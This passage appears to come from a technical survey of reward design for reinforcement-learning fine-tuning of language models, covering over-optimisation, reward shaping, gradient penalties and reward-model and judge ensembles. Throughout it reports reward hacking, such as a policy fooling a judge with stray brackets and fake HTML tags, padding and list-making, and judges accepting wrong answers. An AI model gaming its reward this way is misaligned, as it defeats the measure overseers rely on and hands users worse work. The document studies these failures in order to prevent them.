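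*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practitioners' training logs, however, records four attempts at GDPO, none of which beat a baseline that gated the other rewards behind correctness. The first used five channels, and the practitioners concluded that standardising them had diluted the correctness signal. The mathematics supports this, since with $K$ unrelated channels and equal weights, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, which is 0.45 for five. But one of the other attempts ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the logs are weak evidence against the method itself. Ichihara and colleagues concede that equal weights suit only goals of equal importance. A later section covers methods that adjust the weights during training, as well as correctness tests in which standardised methods collapsed.

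*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave GRPO-trained agents an extra reward for predicting what would happen next. Standardising each reward separately also under-performed here, though the evidence is only two runs. The paper recommends subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, particularly when the main reward varies little within a group, because the division then cancels out the side reward's weight.

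When Nvidia tried that remedy on tool calling, average accuracy was 29.3 percent, slightly below GRPO's, and the share of responses in the correct format fell from 4.7 percent before training to 0. One possible reason is that the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. GRPO would have scaled the format reward up to full size in groups where correctness did not vary, while mean subtraction left it small in every group. If so, the policy could learn the format under GRPO because GRPO erases the weights, which is also why brevity can overrule correctness in another task.

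## Over-optimisation: what happens as a score is pushed harder

A channel can have the influence its developer intended and still give individual responses the wrong score. Training also reinforces responses that score high only because of these errors. The harder a developer optimises the score, the more the errors matter.

### Why selection favours errors

Suppose that a proxy score $\hat X$ is the true quality $X$ plus an error $Z$. A response can score high because it is good or because its error happens to be large and positive, and the top scorer in a group usually has some of both. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected quality of a response with score $\hat x$ is

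$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

The judge's scores for the four stories average 7.25. If the judge's errors average zero and vary as much as true quality does, the fraction is one half. Story A then has an expected quality of about 8.1 instead of 9, and story C about 6.1 instead of 5. Story A still has the highest expected quality, but the judge has probably overrated it by almost a point.

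The effect grows with the number of candidates. In *best-of-n sampling*, a program generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The table gives averages for the kept response when quality and error both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across candidates. The last column is the KL divergence from the original model, which for best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

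| Responses generated | Proxy score | True quality | Error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

Half of every gain in the proxy score is error. True quality still rises, so this kind of noise makes the improvement smaller than the gain in score but doesn't make the policy worse. It can't explain why the quality of the stories from Baldo and colleagues' policy fell while its reward rose. For that to happen, either the errors must have a different distribution or the link between score and quality must weaken as the policy changes.

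### Thin and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. Formally, the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t>0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL limit does not prevent over-optimisation if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed.

A policy could copy the original model except that, with probability $10/t$, it produces a response with a reward above $t$. This would raise its average reward by roughly 10 or more, whatever $t$ is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the original model's chance of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^2$ (a heavy tail) and when it is $e^{-t}$ (a thin tail).

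| Reward threshold $t$ | Heavy tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to raise the average score falls towards zero as the rewards become more extreme, so a policy can do this even under a very tight KL limit. The resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the original model, except that it occasionally gives an absurd response with an enormous score, and its average quality may be no better. Kwa and colleagues named this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

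With thin tails, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues showed that, in this case, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and is independent of the error. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. For example, an error that grows with response length is not independent of quality if length also affects quality.

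The theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but not that training will reach them. To see how likely heavy tails are, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores on random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings the reward model overrated. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.026 in average reward.

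These reward models therefore seem safe from the catastrophic case. A channel with a fixed range, such as a correctness check or a rubric score, can't have a heavy tail. The risk is greater for a channel with no ceiling, such as one that rewards a program for its speedup over a reference solution. One such channel is enough to make a weighted sum heavy-tailed.

### A reward model in place of people

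In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Asking people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. The gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those choices. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

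They measured how far each policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, which would normally be a reason for caution. But they settled on the first one using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

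The first curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero. That gives

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25, at a distance of 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25). Best-of-n sampling needs about 1,400 responses to reach this peak. The gold score would fall back to its starting value at a distance of 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion responses, so in practice best-of-n sampling could lose only part of the gain.

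Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Its curve peaks at a distance of $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$, so the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise mainly reduces $\alpha$, while $\beta$ reflects responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

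One prompt in the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 1,000, it was a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Most people would disagree with that ranking, so the gold model also has errors, and the experiment can't measure the effect of optimising against them.

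### Reward-model size, data and later tests

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same for every size while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but going through the same 2,000 four times made no difference.

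Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It only made the policy settle sooner, which had much the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get the same increase in proxy score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

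*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The general shape is therefore better established than the exact formula.

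The role of data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the possible gain. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy with KL divergence $K$ and a reward signal based on $M$ comparisons can improve by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term reflects the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ random draws is only moderately better than average. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit.

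Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40 percent over that range. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. More preference data therefore helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, so it is unclear whether the same rule holds for reinforcement learning.

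### Turning points in a combined score

Each channel in a combined reward has a point past which it stops being a useful guide. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that this point depends significantly on the channel's correlation with the other channels. They describe their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, as the first study of over-optimisation in composite rewards.

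For example, suppose readers will tolerate 100 extra words in an answer. A coverage score rises by one point for every 50 words of added facts, and a politeness score by one point for every 50 words of added courtesies. The two scores are correlated, since longer answers tend to do well on both. Either score can rise by two points on its own before the answer becomes too long, but if training pushes both equally, each can rise by only one. A developer who measured each score's turning point separately would therefore set both limits too high.

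Their remedy replaces fixed weights with targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used the method as a baseline, describes its aim as staying close to the original model while each reward reaches its target. With $J_i(\pi)$ the policy's average score on channel $i$ and $\theta_i$ the target, a standard way to do this is to maximise

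$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big).$$

The numbers $\lambda_i$ are Lagrange multipliers, and they act as weights that change during training. A simple rule for updating them is

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i-\eta\big(J_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. If the target is 0.6, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the channel averages 0.4, its weight rises by 0.02. If the channel then reaches 0.7, its weight falls by 0.01 at each update until the score comes back down. The method also removes the problem of scale. If a developer multiplies a channel's scores and its target by ten, the weight that the method settles on becomes a tenth as large.

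Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping each reward signal within its useful range improved performance on their evaluation. More recently, Li, Woo and colleagues found that constrained training reduced correctness in their own tests, a result discussed in a later section.

The main difficulty is finding the targets. *Behavior-Supported Regularization* found them by training policies on the reward model without a KL penalty and plotting their scores against a gold model's. This requires a deliberately over-optimised run and a trusted measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the targets within a single run. It avoids the extra runs but still needs an evaluation score to compare targets. If that score is only another proxy, the policy may over-optimise it too.

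A developer with a trusted measure could stop training when that measure peaks, but targets let one channel stop rising while the others continue to improve.

### Flattening the reward near the top

Another way to limit the push is to make high scores worth less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, convert a reward model's score $r$ into

$$r_{\text{RL}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big),$$

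where the $r_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ are the scores of $M$ reference responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the average probability that the response would beat a reference. They call the method Preference As Reward, or PAR. It resembles Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' log-sigmoid, except that the reward now has a floor of 0 as well as a ceiling. An extra point on the reward model raises the reward by about 0.23 for a response that matches the reference and by less than 0.03 for one that is already three points ahead.

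They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with Proximal Policy Optimization. The table gives the policy's win rate against the model it started from, adjusted for length, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The best checkpoint is the saved version of the policy that did best on a separate test set.

| Reward used in training | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
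| Clipped around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Rescaled to the running range | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR was the best method at the end of training, although its lead over simple rescaling was 3.8 points here, less than the five the paper claims. At the best checkpoint, it was no better than the raw score. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't improve peak performance and that hacking would eventually appear in a long enough run. But PAR delays hacking, so a developer can stop at almost any point and still have a good policy. It needs only one reference response per prompt, so it adds little computation.

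Clipping probably failed because its limits were one standard deviation above and below the running mean, so they rose as the policy's scores rose.

PAR matters less under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that three responses are four points ahead of the reference and a fourth is five points ahead. PAR gives them rewards of 0.982, 0.982, 0.982 and 0.993, but the division scales the small gap back up, and the fourth response gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would without PAR. The flattening remains only if another channel also varies within the group or if the developer leaves out the division. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs, PAR was only slightly better than the raw score. They saw no reward hacking in those runs and attribute this to the absence of a critic model, but other GRPO-trained policies, such as Yang and colleagues' medical one, have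 clearly over-optimised.

### Steering away from sharp peaks

Some tricks for raising the score work only in an exact form. A judge may give a wrong answer full marks because of odd formatting, then mark it down if the formatting changes slightly. True quality rarely depends on such details, so a proxy score that changes sharply between similar responses is probably inaccurate for some of them.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this idea to replace the KL penalty. With $J(\phi)$ the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, they maximise

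$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\big\|^2.$$

The second term is the squared size of the gradient, which measures how fast the reward changes as the parameters change. Penalising it steers training towards parameter values where small changes barely affect the reward. To estimate the effect of this penalty, the program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses.

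The policies were small Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In one setting, the reward was the sum of a correctness check and a format check. In the other, it was a score from 1 to 5, given by a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that could see the correct answer. The table gives the policies' true accuracy, with policy sizes in the column headings.

| Method | Rule checks, 0.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
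|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a limit, the larger policy almost stopped solving problems and learned to get high scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, and the gradient penalty did better still. The first column matters more for combined rewards, because neither rule check has a loophole of its own. The unrestricted policy concentrated on the format check, which was easier to satisfy, and its answers were correct somewhat less often. With the gradient penalty, accuracy was higher and format compliance slightly lower.

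The gradient penalty also helped when correctness was the main concern throughout. After step 250 on MATH, a set of harder problems, an unrestricted policy kept improving on the easiest fifth, but its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent. With the penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent.

Ackermann and colleagues also suggest why replacing the KL penalty's reference model during training, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps, can help. In their summarisation runs, the gradient jumped after each replacement and then shrank, and as it shrank the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, these resets raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. Weakening the KL penalty did not produce as high a win rate, so the resets seem to do more than let the policy move further from its starting point.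 But they made no real difference for one of the four models.

The gradient penalty adds little to training time. It lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. Tuning the penalty's strength took more compute because the researchers searched over settings separately for each model size.

The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and it covers only sharp errors. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could steer a policy towards a broad region where the proxy is wrong. They did not observe this, but padding could be an example, because many ways of lengthening an answer may raise its score by similar amounts.

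### Stopping in time

The simplest limit is to stop training at the peak. This requires no change to the reward, and it worked as well as any other method for Fu and colleagues' policies. But the proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so developers need another measure to recognise it. Warning signs that are easier to obtain may help. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs without a limit, the gradient grew as reward hacking began. Comparing the policy with and without its rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose. Combining several reward models, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes, may also delay the decline.

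A single stopping time works poorly for a combined score because its component rewards improve at different speeds. Nvidia's policy was earning almost all of the available reward for length while it still had much to improve in mathematics. Stopping then would have cut out most of the training on mathematics, the main goal.

DeepSeek-AI avoided over-optimisation with DeepSeek-R1 by saving the preference reward models for the last 400 steps, which limited the policy's exposure to those rewards but not to the others. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses, and it lists tasks without a reliable reward as an unsolved problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives another reason for the order, which is that preference rewards became feasible only after earlier training had made the model's reasoning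 solid.

The 400-step figure applies to one policy and one set of reward models. If Gao and colleagues' results carry over, a developer should be able to train for longer without over-optimising by using a larger reward model or one trained on more comparisons, but would still have to measure how much longer.

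## Combining several judges of the same quality

A larger reward model can withstand more optimisation, but a developer can also use several scorers at once. For example, five judges could mark the creativity of each of the four stories. Merging their marks involves no trade-off between competing goals, unlike merging creativity with length, because all five judges estimate the same quality. The fusion rule only has to cancel the judges' errors, and it can cancel less of the error when the judges often make the same mistakes.

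### The limit on averaging

Suppose that scorer $k$ gives a response of true quality $X$ the score $X+Z_k$. Across responses, each error $Z_k$ averages zero and has variance $s^2$, and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of $c$. The variance of the average error over $K$ scorers has $K$ terms of $s^2$ and $K(K-1)$ terms of $cs^2$, all divided by $K^2$:

$$\frac{Ks^2+K(K-1)\,cs^2}{K^2}=s^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{K}\right).$$

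The table gives this variance for $s^2=1$.

| Scorers | $c=0$ | $c=0.2$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose each judge's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $c$. Each error then has a shared part, with variance $cs^2$, and a private part. Averaging the scores shrinks only the private part. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to $0.6s^2$, and adding more can't reduce it below $0.5s^2$.

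Dividing $s^2$ by the variance of the average gives the number of independent scorers that would be equally accurate, often called the number of effective votes:

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)c}.$$

Five scorers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent ones, and the ceiling is $1/c$, or 2.

When a single judge's error has the same variance as true quality, half of any gain in score from selecting high scores is error, as in the earlier best-of-n table. Averaging five such judges, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, lowers that share to 37.5 percent. With unlimited judges at the same correlation, it would still be a third.

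The correlation between the judges' errors can also change during training. A developer measures it on one set of responses, and the policy then learns to produce different ones. Even if averaging removes the reward for fooling a single judge, the policy can still gain from responses that fool all of them, so the correlation measured beforehand may be too low.

### Mean, median, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

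The mean is the obvious rule, and the median and the minimum are alternatives. A fourth rule subtracts a multiple of the scorers' disagreement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, disagreement is the variance of the scores:

$$r=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies the four rules to invented scores from five reward models, with $\lambda=0.5$.

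| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Better answer that one model wrongly rejects | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Nonsense that fools one model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 12 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | −9.1 |
| Padding that fools all five | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

Under the mean, one fooled model is enough to rank nonsense above both honest answers. The minimum prevents this because an answer gets a high combined score only if every model scores it high. But under the minimum, one model's mistaken low score puts the better answer last. The padding wins under every rule because the models agree on a high score for it.

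A harsh judge can set the minimum for most responses, as a strictly scored channel can, and the policy can then exploit that judge's errors as if the other four judges were absent. Under the mean, a constant difference in harshness has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. If the other marks are positive, a judge that breaks and returns 0 for every response makes every minimum 0, so the policy learns nothing. If it returns 0 only occasionally, the update discourages the responses it failed on. Putting the judges on a common scale helps with harshness but not with breakdowns.

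The minimum is also noisier than the mean. If five scorers make independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, the mean's error has a variance of 0.20 and the minimum's has a variance of about 0.45. The minimum is worth using when the main danger is a large error by one scorer, but is a poor way to reduce ordinary noise.

The variance penalty has a different drawback, which is that a higher score from one model can lower the combined reward. Suppose four models agree and the fifth gives a higher score. With $\lambda=0.5$, if the gap exceeds 2.5 points, the response gets a lower reward than if the fifth model had agreed with the rest, even if the fifth model is right. The penalty also depends on the units. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so $\lambda$ must be divided by ten to have the same effect.

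Reward models also need a common zero before a developer can take the minimum or median of their scores. The scores have no natural zero, so two models can agree on every comparison for a prompt but differ by a constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training penalty on $(r_c+r_r)^2$, the squared sum of the scores for the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, which pulls every model towards the same zero.

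### What ensembles gained in 2023

A group of reward models that score the same quality is called an *ensemble*. The two main early experiments used small models by current standards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the data order and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

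In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Combining the ensemble's scores by taking the minimum or by penalising variance showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

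In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the final score. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which lowered the score significantly. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, and about 20 percent when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that only some of the models overrated.

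Going from three models to four helped noticeably, but a fifth added little in most cases. The averaging formula predicts diminishing returns like these.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, asked whether it matters how the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined which part of the training text each version read. They then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

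On held-out preference data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But when two of the largest chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26 percent if they did not. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate one another's choices. Fine-tuning builds on what a model learned in pretraining, so two reward models from the same run inherit many of the same errors and have a higher $c$ in the formula.

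For the largest reward models, the table shows how often the selected response beat one from the original policy. An even larger reward model judged the comparisons.

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Assistant replies, fine-tuning seeds | Assistant replies, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
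| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model averaged 85.3 percent on summaries and 77.9 percent on assistant replies. Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed under every rule, and the mean did best in every column. With the smallest reward models, cautious rules did slightly better than the mean on summaries. That fits the earlier experiment, where even smaller models, noisy labels and far more candidates made one model's large error more likely to decide the outcome.

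Reinforcement learning pushed the policies further from their starting point than best-of-n did, and ensembles did not always prevent over-optimisation. With the smallest reward models, even the pretraining ensemble's score on summaries fell from −0.34 to −0.82 when the researchers weakened the KL penalty.

The bigger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data, and found more reward hacking. To detect over-optimisation, a developer needs an evaluator that is more accurate than the reward and makes different errors.

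### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for habits that the policies had learned and found several that ensembles did not prevent:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8 percent of both preferred and rejected replies in the data were lists, compared with roughly half of the replies after training on the ensemble.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
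- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong.

The reward models disagreed on borderline cases but made the same mistake far from their training data. Their disagreement there was small, so subtracting it would not have helped. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* may have been more optimistic because its gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so any bias in the gold model counted as quality.

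The problem persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent.

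They also tested whether the reward models defer to the user, on questions that each model could answer correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it 24 to 63 percent of the time. Averaging the five models would not remove either bias, because they all err in the same direction.

Length bias, by contrast, differed in direction between models. The oldest model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Averaging the scores could cancel part of this bias, but only if the opposing biases were similar in size.

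Three of the five models came from the same training pipeline, so some similarity is expected. The researchers also measured each bias separately and did not train a policy on the combined scores. Still, the biases appeared across different base models and developers, so they are hard to avoid by choosing a more varied ensemble.

A shared bias has to be corrected in the individual judges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that tracked a bias, such as a dislike of hedging, and removed it before the model calculated its score. This reduced the biases about length and uncertainty. With all the corrections applied, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The method did not work for deference, because removing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

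### Averaging the models instead of their scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every response five times. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{WARM}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m.$$

Averaging the parameters of several reward models produces one model, which scores each response once. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tend to stay close enough for the average to work, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. Ramé and colleagues report that, in a summarisation experiment, a policy trained on the averaged model beat one trained on a single unaveraged reward model 79.4 percent of the time.

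The method relies on shared pretraining, so it cannot combine separately pretrained models, whose errors Eisenstein and colleagues found to be less alike. It also produces only one score, so a developer cannot take the minimum of several scores or subtract a penalty for disagreement among them.

Another way to save computation is to give one network several output layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained policies on three separate reward models and on one model with three outputs, and the gold scores were similar. The three outputs share nearly all of their network, so three full models trained from the same starting point may have added little diversity.

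### Judge panels

Prompted judges are easier to diversify, since a developer can choose models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on tasks that included deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same formula, any number of judges with that correlation would be worth at most about 2.6 independent ones.

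Later studies found similar overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a panel of five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, and a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
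|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one might expect in Kohli's panel, where the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Even on items where all the judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

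Kohli's panel scored 72.0 percent on the main dataset, about the same as its best member (71.8). On the other three datasets, the best member beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points. More elaborate voting methods barely helped. But a developer needs labelled examples to identify the best judge, and the average member scored only 67.5 percent on the main dataset, so a panel offers some protection against choosing a poor judge. *SynthAVE* reports that its panel beat every individual judge, so the result also varies by task.

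More effective votes do not guarantee a more accurate panel. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, which raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On preference pairs from RewardBench 2, this mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, while the three-member frontier panel was right 93.3 percent of the time with only 1.4 effective votes. On a safety dataset where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent. The results differ because the average's error depends on how large each judge's errors are ($s^2$) as well as how much they overlap ($c$).

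### When a policy trains against the judges

Kohli and Hossain and colleagues tested votes on fixed sets of answers. Voting faces a harder test during training, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the judges overrate. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which Qwen3 policies trained on grade-school mathematics against judges that had no answer key. The judges' pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers from these policies, so a panel drawn from those families would have credited some of the same errors.

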